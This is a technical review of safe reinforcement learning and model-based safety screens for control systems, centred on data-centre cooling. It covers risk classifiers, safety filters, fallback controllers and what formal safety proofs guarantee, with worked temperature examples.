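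Long-run estimates matter when a state seems safe but no sequence of actions can prevent later damage. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, call such states supercritical and give a simulated gas turbine as an example. Above half fuel, humming in the combustion chamber grows at every step, and the controller can cut fuel by only 0.05 a step. A classifier with a one-step horizon would label a turbine at fuel 0.9 and humming 2 as safe. By their equations, the turbine still earns a high reward in that state, but its humming reaches the damaging range within four steps whatever the controller does.

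A controller seldom gets trapped this way in a cooling plant. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) argue in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that in physical systems such as cooling, adjusting the action over one or a few steps is usually enough to respect a limit. The main exception is equipment that can't restart quickly, such as BCOOLER's chillers with their two-hour rule.

A safety critic's estimates also depend on the policy that produced its data. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that if the data come partly from an early, reckless policy, even a cautious action can look dangerous because reckless actions followed it. They therefore trained the critic on data from policies whose actions it was already restricting.

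The fourth approach uses the transition model's uncertainty in place of risk. In Zhang and colleagues' method, an action whose outcome is too uncertain sends the simulated plant to a HALT state with a fixed penalty, which the policy learns to avoid. This needs no record of violations, but an unfamiliar action isn't always dangerous. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) gives very high fan speeds and water flow as a safe but expensive action for a data centre. If the old controller never used those settings, the ensemble's predictions for them may differ widely, and a screen based on disagreement would block the emergency response. Such a screen could also allow a dangerous action whose outcome is predictable, such as one that lets a hall overheat every hot afternoon.

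### Why violations are scarce in the data

Suppose a hall exceeds its limit once a year, for two hours. With five-minute records and a 15-minute horizon, about 26 of the year's 105,120 records are labeled positive. A classifier that always predicts "safe" would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The 26 records also come from a single event. If a chiller failed that day, they contain a lot of information about chiller failure but almost none about which fan speeds are dangerous.

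One remedy is to cause failures where they do no harm. Zhong and colleagues ran a deliberately under-trained policy in a robot simulator, so about 12% of their examples were failures. Srinivasan and colleagues let the learner fail on an easier version of the task first, and Thananjeyan and colleagues used a small number of controlled demonstrations of violations. For a cooling plant, the designer could simulate pump failures and blocked fans. The classifier still learns nothing about faults the simulator doesn't include, and its probabilities will be far too high for the real plant. If failures make up 12% of the training records but 0.025% of the plant's records, an output of 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 0.2%, even if simulated failures look the same as real ones.

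A near miss, such as a peak of 31.6 °C, also provides information about what brings a hall close to the 32 °C limit, and a model that predicts peak temperature uses it automatically. What happens above the highest temperature in the logs is uncertain. Near the limit, a chiller may already be at full capacity, so a model that extends the trend from cooler days can predict too low a peak.

The designer can also train the model on a stricter, artificial limit. If the hall spends 2% of the year above 30 °C, a classifier for that limit has about 2,100 positive records instead of 26. However, the screen then rejects some actions that would have been safe, and readings above the two limits may have different causes. If warm afternoons cause most readings above 30 °C and failed pumps cause most above 32 °C, the extra records contain little information about the real danger. Dalal and colleagues also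 tightened their limits, but they did so because their simulated objects had momentum and needed room to turn.

Physical laws can be used to predict violations without any recorded examples. The heat balance predicts 32.2 °C at 7 kg of air a second even if the hall has never been above 29 °C. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* proposes supervising a learner's exploration with known physics for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues argue that physical constraints reduce the transition model's largest errors by ruling out impossible predictions. But an equation covers only the faults that someone included in it, which may not include a clogged filter.

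For cooling, a peak predictor built on a physical equation is probably the best starting point, because it uses ordinary records. Covering equipment failures still requires simulated examples. Luo and colleagues found that a model trained on logs from a rule-based controller had learned to ignore the actions. None of the four remedies corrects this problem unless the new examples also vary the actions.

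### Rules that accept or reject an action

With a classifier or a safety critic, the simplest screen is a threshold:

accept u if p(x, u) ≤ p_max

A lower threshold makes the system more cautious. In one test by Srinivasan and colleagues, a simulated spider could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a long way round. It crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2 and went round with a threshold of 0.05.

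A threshold that seems strict for one decision can be loose over a day. A day has 96 periods of 15 minutes. If each carried an independent 1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one would be 62%.

The threshold is also of little use unless the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, and a model can rank actions correctly without being calibrated. Zhong and colleagues trained one collision model with a calibration term in its loss and one without. The two models ranked dangerous cases almost equally well, scoring 0.88 and 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 4 percentage points with the term and 14 without it.

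They also set the rejection threshold with a conformal method, which uses held-out records to bound the error rate on similar data. To keep the share of missed violations to 5%, this method again needs records of violations, at least 19 independent ones. Collecting that many would take 19 years in the hall that overheats once a year.

With a peak predictor, the usual rule adds a safety margin to the predicted peak μ:

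accept u if μ + kσ ≤ b

For a lower limit, the rule subtracts the margin instead. If the errors are normally distributed and σ is correct, an action allowed with k = 2 has at most a 2.3% chance of violating the limit.

Suppose the limit is 32 °C, the margin is two standard deviations, and the planner proposes three actions:

| Action | Power | Predicted peak | Peak plus margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
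| A | 80 kW | 31.2 ± 0.5 °C | 32.2 °C | rejected |
| B | 86 kW | 30.7 ± 0.4 °C | 31.5 °C | accepted |
| C | 95 kW | 29.5 ± 0.3 °C | 30.1 °C | accepted |

A uses the least power but fails. B and C both pass, and the controller chooses B because it uses 9 kW less than C.

Suppose the model wrongly estimates A's spread as 0.3 °C, as an ensemble would if it left out 0.4 °C of ordinary scatter. A's peak plus margin falls to 31.8 °C, so A passes and the controller chooses it. The estimated risk of a violation is about 0.4%, but the real risk is 5.5%, roughly 14 times as high, even though the predicted peak hasn't changed. A would pass with any estimated spread of 0.4 °C or less, so underestimating the spread by 0.1 °C is enough to cause this mistake.

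A planner's search can also find dangerous actions that the risk model wrongly passes as safe. BCOOLER scores up to 100,000 candidate actions at each step. If 10,000 of them were dangerous and the screen wrongly passed one in a thousand of those, ten would remain, probably among the actions ranked highest by the planner.

A softer rule lowers an action's weight without rejecting it. Ezeji, Ziegltrum and colleagues (2025), in *BC-MPPI*, add this to the MPPI planner, which averages many plans. They multiply each plan's weight by its estimated probability of respecting every limit. For a single temperature limit, that probability is

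P(safe) = Φ((b − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. Action A has a probability of 94.5%, so it would keep nearly all of its weight, although the two-standard-deviation rule rejects it. The softer rule mainly removes plans that are likely to fail, which may be too lenient for a plant that makes hundreds of decisions a day.

### Correcting an action or penalising it

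Instead of rejecting an action, a screen can make the smallest change that brings it within the limit. For a proposed action u₀, it solves

minimise ½‖u − u₀‖² subject to predicted reading ≤ b

Dalal and colleagues found a fast way to do this. They trained a neural network to output g, the sensitivity of the reading to each part of the action, and approximated the next reading as y + gᵀu, where y is the present one. If only one limit is at stake, the corrected action is

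u = u₀ − λg, with λ = max(0, (gᵀu₀ + y − b) / gᵀg)

Suppose a hall at 31 °C has two fans, and changes in fan speed are measured in units of 10%. If g = (−0.6, −0.2), speeding up the first fan by 10% cools the hall by 0.6 °C, and speeding up the second by 10% cools it by 0.2 °C. The planner proposes slowing them by 20% and 10%, or u₀ = (−2, −1), which gives a predicted 32.4 °C. The formula gives λ = 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 and a corrected action of (−1.4, −0.8). The controller therefore slows the fans by 14% and 8%, which brings the predicted temperature down to the limit of 32 °C.

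The corrected action lies exactly on the limit, so the designer must first subtract a safety margin from b. The formula also fails when several limits bind at once, which seems likely in a hall with dozens of sensors. In that case, the controller needs a general optimiser. *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve* (2021) applies a related method to a district cooling system, using linear programming to find the smallest adjustment that keeps its power below a cap. The physics-based correction of Wang and colleagues is another cooling example.

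The smallest safe change to an action can be a poor choice. Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Triggered Search* that for a robot driving straight at a wall, the smallest safe change is to stop, which leaves it stuck there. They added a penalty for lost speed, so that a sideways detour at half speed counts as a smaller change than stopping. In a cooling plant, the smallest change depends on the units, because one degree of setpoint counts the same as one per cent of fan speed unless the designer scales them.

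A fourth rule puts the risk into the planner's score:

score = reward − λ · risk

This is easy to add and always leaves the planner with a best action. But it also lets the planner accept more risk to save energy, and how much more depends on λ. In the three-action example, the planner picks A if λ is below about 111 kW and B if it is above. Someone has to choose λ, and BCOOLER's designers struggled to get this kind of figure from site managers.

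Ezeji and colleagues compared their weighting with a version of MPPI that only penalised violations. On a simulated quadrotor, the penalised planner never reached its target, and its collisions rose quickly as they added obstacles. They concluded that penalties alone are inadequate, but reported only one fixed penalty of 1,000, and another value might have done better. Many controllers combine a penalty during training with a hard screen during deployment, as in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

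### When no action passes

Even a good screen will sometimes reject every proposed action, but the controller must still send the plant a command. In that case, Srinivasan and colleagues' controller chooses the action with the lowest estimated risk. In their tests, such actions typically steadied the robot but kept it from making further progress. This fallback requires no extra components, but it relies on the risk model in the conditions where training examples are scarcest.

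Thananjeyan and colleagues instead train a second policy only to reduce risk. It takes over whenever the main policy proposes an action whose risk is above the threshold. Zhong and colleagues use a sequence of fallbacks: the robot first tries to stop safely, then to back up to its last safe state, then to search again with more candidates, and finally asks a human for help.

The first of these steps doesn't work for a cooling plant, because stopping the equipment would overheat the servers. The nearest equivalent to a safe stop is to run full cooling or switch to the plant's old controller. Hans and colleagues suggested using an old controller as a fallback in 2008, provided that it acts safely.

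The quality of the fallback also affects how strict the screen has to be. When Hans and colleagues replaced a hand-written fallback with one learned from only 324 recorded steps, exploration stayed safe but was less extensive. They estimated risk by assuming that the fallback would take over after each trial action, so a weaker fallback made more actions look unsafe.

The fallback also has to start in time. Zhong and colleagues accept a plan only if the robot could still brake safely after carrying out the next part of it. The equivalent check for a hall is whether full cooling from the predicted state would keep the temperature below 32 °C.

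Contradictory limits can leave a controller with no permitted action even when there is no danger. This happened to BCOOLER, and no risk model could have helped. Zhong and colleagues recommend reporting the collision rate together with how often each fallback is used, because a controller that constantly stops can look very safe.

### Early learned safety critics

Learning risk separately from reward predates most deep reinforcement learning. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011, first published in a journal in 2005), Geibel and Wysotzki defined risk as the probability of entering an error state and learned it as a second value function alongside the one for reward. Their algorithm maximised a weighted reward minus the risk, raising the reward's weight until the risk passed a chosen threshold. They applied it to a chemical feed tank that had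 to deliver a steady outflow while its level and concentrations stayed within bounds.

Hans and colleagues added the fallback three years later, and trained their model to predict the lowest future reward instead of a probability. Dalal and colleagues named data-centre cooling as a motivation for their safety layer, the correction formula above, though they tested it on simulated objects moving within boundaries. The layer prevented every violation during training. But the sensitivity model had learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, which no operator would allow in a working data centre.

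The two safety critics of 2020 used neural networks to estimate long-run risk. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at 0.3 metres a second and then at 0.4. While learning the faster gait, it fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. When a robot hand learned to turn a cube, the critic reduced drops but was overcautious, and the unrestricted learner performed better. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and a physical robot. It traded off violations and successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best earlier method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on the robot.

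These results are encouraging for robots that can fall over without serious consequences, but they are weaker evidence for cooling plants, where the critic would have far fewer failures to train on.

### Should the risk model be separate?

Geibel and Wysotzki gave an early argument for estimating risk separately from reward. If a designer only attaches a large negative reward to an explosion, the best policy will generally avoid explosions, but the designer can't tell from the reward how likely they still are. A separate estimate of that probability can be compared with a threshold. Geibel and Wysotzki also thought it inappropriate to put an explosion on the same scale as a chemical plant's yield when lives are at stake.

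Keeping the risk model separate also makes training and tuning easier. The risk model can learn from simulated failures that would distort an energy model, and an operator can make the screen stricter without changing how the planner values energy. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that a single policy trained both to perform a task and to avoid violations often performs worse at the task, because exploring conflicts with avoiding violations. A separate risk model may also carry over to a new task, and Srinivasan and colleagues used theirs this way.

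A third benefit is that engineers can audit the risk model separately from the controller. Ezeji and colleagues describe theirs as a version-controlled component that a team can retest whenever new data arrive. The model gives each plan a single safety score, and a simple monitor can switch to a verified controller if the score falls too low. Their results show why such checks are useful, since the risk model explained only 8% of the variation in constraint violations on held-out data. The controller still had fewer collisions than ordinary MPPI in the most complex scenes, but it's unclear how much of that improvement came from accurate risk estimates.

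The main argument against relying on separate transition and risk models is that both can miss the same dangerous actions. Suppose each model misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, both models miss 1% of these actions. If they were trained on the same logs and miss the same cases, both miss 10%, and the second model adds no protection. A temperature sensor that reads a degree too low would also cause errors in both models.

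Deng and colleagues link the models even more closely by training their risk model on the transition model's predicted states instead of the real ones. The risk model can then learn to allow for the transition model's usual errors. But if the transition model leaves out the effect of a blocked fan, it will predict a cool hall, and the risk model has no other information about what the action will do.

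Separation can also slow learning, because when a fallback replaces a rejected action, the main policy may never connect its proposal with the result and can keep proposing the same action. Thananjeyan and colleagues fixed this by recording the outcome under the proposed action instead of the one the robot took. This correction belongs only in the policy's training data. A transition model trained on it would learn the wrong physics, since the proposed airflow, for example, didn't produce the recorded temperature.

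For a cooling plant, there is a strong case that a separate risk model makes tuning and auditing easier. The case that it provides independent protection is much weaker, unless the model uses different data, different sensors or a physical equation. Zhong and colleagues add a final check with no learned parts, which tests each plan against the robot's known shape, speed limits and stopping distance. The learned risk score can reorder the plans that pass this check but can't restore one that fails. The check can still miss hazards, including loads missing from the robot's specification and obstacles that its sensors can't detect.

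## What mathematical proofs guarantee

Every proof that a learning controller is safe relies on assumptions about the plant, such as a limit on the transition model's error. The proofs also differ in what they guarantee, and these differences matter a lot for equipment that runs all year.

### Four kinds of promise

Suppose a controller for the example hall acts every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year. A proof of its safety could take any of these forms:

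| Promise | Mathematical form | What it still allows in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No violation ever | state within limits at every step, for every disturbance in a stated range | nothing, while disturbances stay in range |
| Limited risk per step | P(violation at step t) ≤ ε, for each t | about 10 steps in violation, if ε = 0.01% |
| Limited risk over a whole run | P(any violation) ≤ δ | a 5% chance of any number of violations, if δ = 5% |
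| Limited expected cost | E[total cost of violations] ≤ d | any violations whose average cost is within d |

The strictest guarantee relies on an invariant set, which Schoellig and colleagues define as a set of states that the plant never leaves once it is inside. If every state in the set respects the limits, a plant that starts there stays safe indefinitely. This works only when disturbances have a known maximum. A normally distributed disturbance has no maximum, so a designer who models the weather that way has to accept some risk. Server heat has a maximum because the power supply limits it. If the servers in the example hall could jump from 100 to 120 kW at any moment, the fans would need to move about 8.5 kg of air a second at all times to hold 32 °C. That takes about 21% more fan power than moving the 8 kg a second that was enough for 100 kW.

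A limit on the risk per step is easier to meet. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) proves a guarantee of this kind, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) works out what it means over time. If the risk per step is at most ε, the expected number of unsafe states over T steps is at most εT. A year has 105,120 five-minute steps, so a limit of 0.01% per step allows an expected 10.5 or so violations a year. If the steps were independent and each carried that risk, the chance of a year without any violations would be about 1 in 37,000. In a real hall, hot readings follow one another, so the 10.5 steps might be a single event of about 50 minutes, which the guarantee doesn't distinguish from separate violations.

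The bound can also be pessimistic. Pfrommer and colleagues shrank the safe region slightly to leave a buffer, and their simulated quadrotor then trained for a million steps without a violation. However, their proof assumes that the controller already knows the plant's equations and that they are linear.

For a 95% chance of a year without a violation, the designer can divide the remaining 5% risk evenly among all the steps, which allows each step a risk of about 1 in 2.1 million. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, prove a stronger result, a limit on total risk that doesn't depend on how long the plant runs. They can do this because they assume that the present state and action fully determine the next state, so the only uncertainty is whether the model's error bounds are correct. The plant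 never commits a violation if those bounds are correct, but the theorem doesn't limit how often violations occur if they are wrong.

A budget for expected cost is the weakest of the four guarantees, although it is common in reinforcement learning. Koller and colleagues object that it permits arbitrarily large and frequent violations, because it constrains only the average. The unit matters too. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) uses kelvin-hours, where one kelvin-hour is one degree beyond the limit for one hour. With a limit of 32 °C, a budget of 10 kelvin-hours would allow a server hall to spend ten hours at 33 °C or one hour at 42 °C. This may be a sensible measure of discomfort in an office, but the two cases are very different for servers.

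### Why a safe action always remains

Koller and colleagues' proof is worth following in detail, because many later methods use the same argument. Their controller works like this:

1. It treats the next state as h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is a rough physical model and g is that model's unknown error. A Gaussian process learns g from data.
2. It bounds the remaining error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true g lies within βσ of the prediction, where σ is the predicted standard deviation and β is a confidence factor.
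3. It computes an ellipsoid, an oval region that contains every state the plant could be in after one step, then another for two steps, and so on. Each ellipsoid allows for the model's error and for the spread of the previous ellipsoid.
4. It accepts a plan only if every ellipsoid lies within the limits and the last one lies inside a safe set. From any state in this set, a trusted backup controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely.
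5. It carries out the first action and plans again. If it finds no acceptable plan, it carries out the next action of the last accepted plan. When that plan runs out, the backup controller takes over.

The proof is by induction. The plant starts in the safe set, where the backup controller is enough to keep it safe. At every later step, the controller either finds a new plan or still has the rest of an old one, which leads back to the safe set. The controller therefore always has a safe action, as long as the error bounds hold.

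Suppose full cooling can keep the hall below 32 °C indefinitely if it starts below 29 °C. The hall is now at 30 °C, and the planner proposes reducing cooling for one step to save energy, then returning to full cooling for two. The predicted temperatures are 30.5 ± 0.3, 29.6 ± 0.6 and 28.1 ± 0.8 °C. The hall can't exceed 30.8 °C and ends no higher than 28.9 °C, so the controller accepts the plan. Five minutes later the hall is at 30.7 °C, and the search for a new plan fails. The controller carries out the second step of the old plan. The predicted ranges already allowed for 30.7 °C at this point, so the old plan still brings the hall into the safe set, below 29 °C.

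The proof depends heavily on β. For a Gaussian process, Koller and colleagues use

β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here λ measures the noise in the data, γ measures how much the records could reveal about g, and B is an upper limit on how complicated g is. Suppose B = 1, λ = 0.1 and γ = 20. Making the guarantee much stricter, by reducing δ from 5% to 0.01%, raises β only from about 3.0 to 3.2. But if the true B is 5 instead of 1, β should be about 7. The data can't confirm B, because g can look smooth at every recorded point and still jump between them.

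The controller also makes a second, longer plan for performance, which shares its first action with the safety plan. The safety plan can be short because it only has to include a way back to safety. If it's too long, the ellipsoids grow until no plan passes. In a test on an inverted pendulum (a rod balanced on its end), the controller explored best with a four-step safety plan and became too cautious with a five-step one.

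The other test was a cart-pole, a cart that has to carry an upright pole along a rail. Koller and colleagues compared their controller with one that had probabilistic limits but no plan for returning to safety. Over six repetitions of eight episodes each, the comparison controller failed in 42 of 48 episodes when it planned 5 steps ahead, 5 of 48 when it planned 10 and 9 of 48 when it planned 15. Their controller, with a two-step safety plan, never failed. It performed almost as well as the comparison controller at 15 steps but much worse at 10, where its total penalty for distance from the goal was 661, compared with the other's 164.

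These results support the idea of always keeping a way back to a safe state, but they don't test the theorem. Both systems were simulations with a few state variables, while the server hall that Zhan and colleagues controlled has about 80 readings. Koller and colleagues fixed β at 2 because the value required by the proof can be too conservative. They also designed the backup controller from the simulator's true equations, which nobody has for a real plant. Even if the 48 episodes were independent, seeing no failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

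### Filters that work with any planner

A predictive safety filter applies the same argument to actions from any source, including a neural network that knows nothing about limits. Given a proposed action u₀, it solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to every predicted state being within the limits and the last being in the safe set

If the proposed action still allows a return to the safe set, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change that allows a return. The correction formula of Dalal and colleagues also makes the smallest change, but it checks only the next reading.

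Schoellig and colleagues compare this filter with two alternatives. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the whole safe region in advance on a grid of states. With ten grid points per reading, five readings need 100,000 points and 80 readings need 10⁸⁰, which rules it out for most plants. A control barrier function b(x) is positive inside the safe region and limits how fast the plant may approach the edge:

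b(next state) − b(present state) ≥ −α·b(present state)

For the hall, b could be 32 minus the temperature. With α = 0.2, the temperature could rise by at most 0.4 °C in a step from 30 °C, and by at most 0.1 °C from 31.5 °C. This check is quick, but it guarantees safety only if the plant always has an action that satisfies it. Such a function is generally hard to find for nonlinear plants. A predictive filter needs only a small safe set because it plans ahead at each step.

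Wabersich and colleagues' version allows random disturbances of any size, so it limits the risk of a violation at each step instead of guaranteeing no violations. It uses a linear model and assumes that, with a stated probability, the model's error stays within a known set. They demonstrated it on a simulated car.

Until recently, filters with rigorous proofs mostly used physical equations or Gaussian processes, which don't cope well with large logs. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, extend the proof to ensembles of neural networks. Earlier filters with ensembles often failed, they report, because the planner could exploit predictions in regions with little data. Their filter, UPSi, therefore adds a second requirement. At every step of the plan, it computes

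certainty = scatter² / (scatter² + disagreement²)

and averages this over the readings. These are the same scatter and disagreement that make up an ensemble's full spread. If the scatter is 0.4 °C and the networks disagree by 0.3 °C, the certainty is 0.64. If they disagree by 0.8 °C, it falls to 0.2. UPSi allows only plans that stay above a chosen threshold throughout. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar rule and counts leaving the well-modelled region as a failure in itself.

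UPSi also needs starting data from a controller that already keeps the plant safe. Most cooling plants have such a controller. This requirement deals with the earlier problem that a screen based on disagreement could block an unfamiliar emergency response. The data includes the backup controller's usual actions, so the ensemble should be certain about them. If the logs never include full cooling, though, the backup has to be the ordinary rule-based program.

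The proof assumes that, above the threshold, the ensemble's average prediction has no bias and its predicted scatter is never too small. This means assuming that networks that agree are right, even though they may share a mistake. The experiments also used a simplified version of the method, which was substantially safer during exploration on standard simulated tasks than earlier filters with neural networks and performed about as well as ordinary model-based learning. These results are good evidence that the certainty rule is useful, but they don't show that the proof's assumptions hold in practice.

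### Safety margins from recorded errors

Conformal constraint tightening sets the safety margin from past prediction errors and needs no assumptions about the plant's equations. The designer measures the model's error on n cases it wasn't trained on and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. To limit the failure rate to α, the designer takes the error q at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and tightens the safety limit by q. With 100 cases and α = 10%, q is the 91st smallest error. If q is 0.8 °C and the temperature limit is 32 °C, the planner has to keep the predicted temperature below 31.2 °C.

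The guarantee from conformal prediction holds even if the model is poor, because a poor model gets a larger margin. It mainly assumes that the new case and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 0.01% also takes at least 9,999 cases. A plant records that many five-minute steps in 35 days, but neighbouring records are nearly identical, and 35 days in spring don't include a heatwave.

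*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) applies the method to whole plans for simulated robots. The error is the largest distance between the predicted and true paths at any point in a plan. In tests on a quadrotor, plans made without a margin completed about 55% of tasks. Plans made with a margin completed about 80% when the guaranteed rate was 30%, and 100% when it was 90%. With larger margins, the planner also failed more often to find a plan.

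Some proofs guarantee safety across a range of tasks, but not on each one. This is a serious weakness for a cooling plant, because a controller could overheat the hall on all of the hottest 10% of afternoons and still meet a guarantee of safety on 90% of afternoons.

*End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control* (Xu, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate margin for each step ahead, because errors grow along a rollout. In a detailed simulation of a home, the margins eliminated temperature violations for two learned policies in a stress test and reduced them by 99.4% for a conventional planner. But the margins can grow until they leave no permitted temperature. If a home has to stay between 20 and 24 °C, a margin of 2 °C at each end leaves only 22 °C.

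Xu and colleagues then certify the finished controller with fresh tests, using Hoeffding's inequality. If a controller respects the limits in a share p of N independent tests, then with confidence 1 − δ

true probability ≥ p − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

The median certified probability was 0.814 for their method and 0 for conventional training. The certificate covers one executed step, so in a plant with 288 steps a day, 0.814 would allow up to 54 steps in violation every day, far more than expected from the stress test. The inequality gives loose bounds for rare events. Using it to certify 99.99% with 95% confidence would take about 150 million independent tests, even if the controller passed them all. An exact calculation for a record without failures needs about 30,000 tests.

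### Starting from a trusted action or controller

*Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, written at Google with data-centre cooling in mind, starts from a single action that experts know to be safe, such as very high fan speed and water flow. The method assumes that the plant is linear and that its response to a fixed action settles down. It then explores in a cycle:

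1. Fit a linear model to the data so far, and calculate how far its coefficients could be from the true ones.
2. Draw a ball of actions around the safe one. Search for the worst case, which is the combination of possible coefficients and actions in the ball that brings the plant closest to breaking a limit.
3. If even the worst case respects the limits, double the ball's radius and search again. If it doesn't, try a smaller radius.
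4. Explore at random inside the largest ball that passed. The new data reduce the uncertainty in the coefficients, so the next ball can be larger.

Google's researchers tested this on a simplified model of one air unit with five state variables, two controls and a step of 30 seconds. If the model's coefficients could be wrong by more than about 2.15% overall, the method permitted only the original safe action and could not explore. The researchers also let the method start new balls around other actions that it had found to be safe, which made learning faster. After 20,000 steps, about a week of operation, the calculated error bound was 0.022 with several balls and 0.031 with one. The true errors were 0.0045 and 0.0075, so the bounds were four to five times the true errors.

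The tested method guarantees less than it might seem to, for two reasons. First, it keeps only the expected temperature below the limit. If the expected temperature is 31.9 °C and the ordinary scatter is 0.4 °C, the hall exceeds 32 °C about 40% of the time. Second, the search for the worst case is approximate. If it misses a dangerous combination, the method treats the ball as safe. The researchers also derived a strict formula, but it was too cautious, so they used the search instead.

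*Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* starts from a trusted controller instead, such as the rules that already run a cooling plant. At every step h of every run, it guarantees that

J ≤ (1 + λ)J† + hb

Here J is the learned controller's total cost so far, J† is what the old controller's would have been, and λ and b set how much worse the learned one may do. J† can't be measured because the old controller isn't running, so the method limits how far each action may depart from the old controller's choice, and allows larger departures after a period of low cost. The method requires known limits on how sharply the cost and the next state respond to an action, and an old controller whose response to a small disturbance stays within known bounds. The experiments were on scheduling computing work to reduce carbon emissions.

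A guarantee that holds in every run is unusually strong, but this one limits accumulated cost rather than temperature. Suppose the cost is the number of degrees above 27 °C, added up over the 288 steps in a day, and the old controller would have reached 20. With λ = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the learned controller may reach 36.4. If it has reached only 20 with three steps left, it can hold the hall at 32.4 °C for all three. Counting violations instead of degrees would fall outside the proof, which requires a cost that changes gradually with temperature, because a count jumps at the limit.

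### Whether a cooling plant meets the premises

Most of these proofs require the model's errors to stay within a known bound. A cooling plant may well meet this condition in ordinary operation, since temperatures change smoothly and within a narrow range. The condition is harder to meet when equipment switches on or off, because the proofs for Gaussian processes and ensembles assume a smooth response, and a chiller changes the plant's behavior abruptly when it starts. A filter that clogs over several months also changes the behavior that the model learned, so a bound that was correct in January may be wrong by June. Operators can at least monitor this by checking how often real readings fall outside the predicted range.

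Conformal margins require new disturbances to resemble past ones. New racks, a heatwave, a different mix of computing jobs or the learned controller itself can break this assumption. Suppose the old controller kept the hall between 25 and 28 °C, and the designer set the margin from errors in that range. The new controller saves energy by running at 30 or 31 °C, where the errors may be larger. The margin should come from the new controller's own operation, but the controller needs a margin before it can operate. The designer should therefore raise the temperature in stages and recalculate the margin at each one, much as Google's method enlarges its ball of actions.

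The backup has to work from every state in the safe set, at any time. Full cooling is a good backup on most days, but it usually shares chillers, pumps and a power supply with the learned controller. If cooling stops completely, 100 kW of heat warms the 1,200 kg of air in the example hall by about 5 °C a minute. The hall would go from 28 to 32 °C in 48 seconds, well within the five minutes between decisions. Racks and walls would absorb some heat and slow the warming, but no choice of setpoints could prevent it. A proof that assumes a working backup therefore doesn't cover failures of this shared equipment, which are probably the ones that worry operators most. Operators can test the backup regularly and should shrink the safe set whenever a chiller is out of service.

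Koller and colleagues note that their proof assumes access to the plant's true state. A temperature sensor that reads 1 °C low would violate this assumption. In the earlier example with three actions, action B passed the screen with a predicted peak of 30.7 ± 0.4 °C and an estimated violation risk of about 0.06%. With the faulty sensor, the true peak would be about 31.7 °C and the risk about 23%. The records wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a hall at 32.5 °C would be logged as 31.5 °C.

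If the designer knows the largest possible sensor error, they can repair the proof. Koller and colleagues suggest starting the first ellipsoid from every state consistent with the reading. With a 1 °C allowance for sensor error, B fails the screen and the controller has to choose C, which uses 9 kW more.

Tampering is harder to cover, because an attacker who controls a sensor can make it report any value, so its error has no useful bound. Comparing several sensors helps if the attacker controls only some of them. A limit can apply to every sensor, to their average or to their median, as Google's researchers mention. If one of three sensors reads 5 °C low, the average falls by 1.7 °C, while the median shifts by no more than the ordinary difference between the sensors. But the median would also barely change if a single rack had a real hot spot. A physical check can add some protection, since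 the hall temperature should roughly match the value calculated from the supply temperature, airflow and server power. An attacker who can change all of those readings consistently would still pass it.

Finally, the computer has to find an answer in time, which is rarely a problem for cooling. If the search fails or runs late in Koller and colleagues' method, the controller continues with the last accepted plan, which only increases energy use. In Google's method, a failed search can compromise safety, because the ball passes when the search finds no dangerous case. Some controllers, such as Pfrommer and colleagues', relax the limits when they find no plan within them. This keeps the controller running, but the plant then needs a separate check to tell a safe plan from a relaxed one.

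### Why accuracy on average isn't enough

None of these premises is about a risk model's average accuracy, which is what designers most often measure. Suppose a planner considers 100,000 candidate actions, 10,000 of them unsafe. A risk model that catches 99% of the unsafe actions and accepts all the safe ones leaves 90,000 safe actions and 100 unsafe ones.

If about 1 in 900 of the actions that the risk model approves at each decision is unsafe, a controller that picked among them at random would choose an unsafe action about 0.1% of the time. But the controller picks the action that scores best on its objective, and that action tends to run close to the safety limit. If each unsafe action were 100 times as likely as each safe one to score best, the chance of choosing an unsafe action would be 10%. If every unsafe action scored better than every safe one, the controller would always choose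 an unsafe one. The same risk model, with the same test score, could therefore lead to a violation once in 900 decisions or in every decision, depending on how the controller's objective ranks the approved actions.

Improving the risk model helps less than one might expect. If the model screens 10,000 unsafe actions and its mistakes are independent, it can miss only about one in a million to have a 99% chance of letting none through. The mistakes usually aren't independent, because similar actions get similar predictions, so the model is likely to block or let through a whole group of unsafe actions together.

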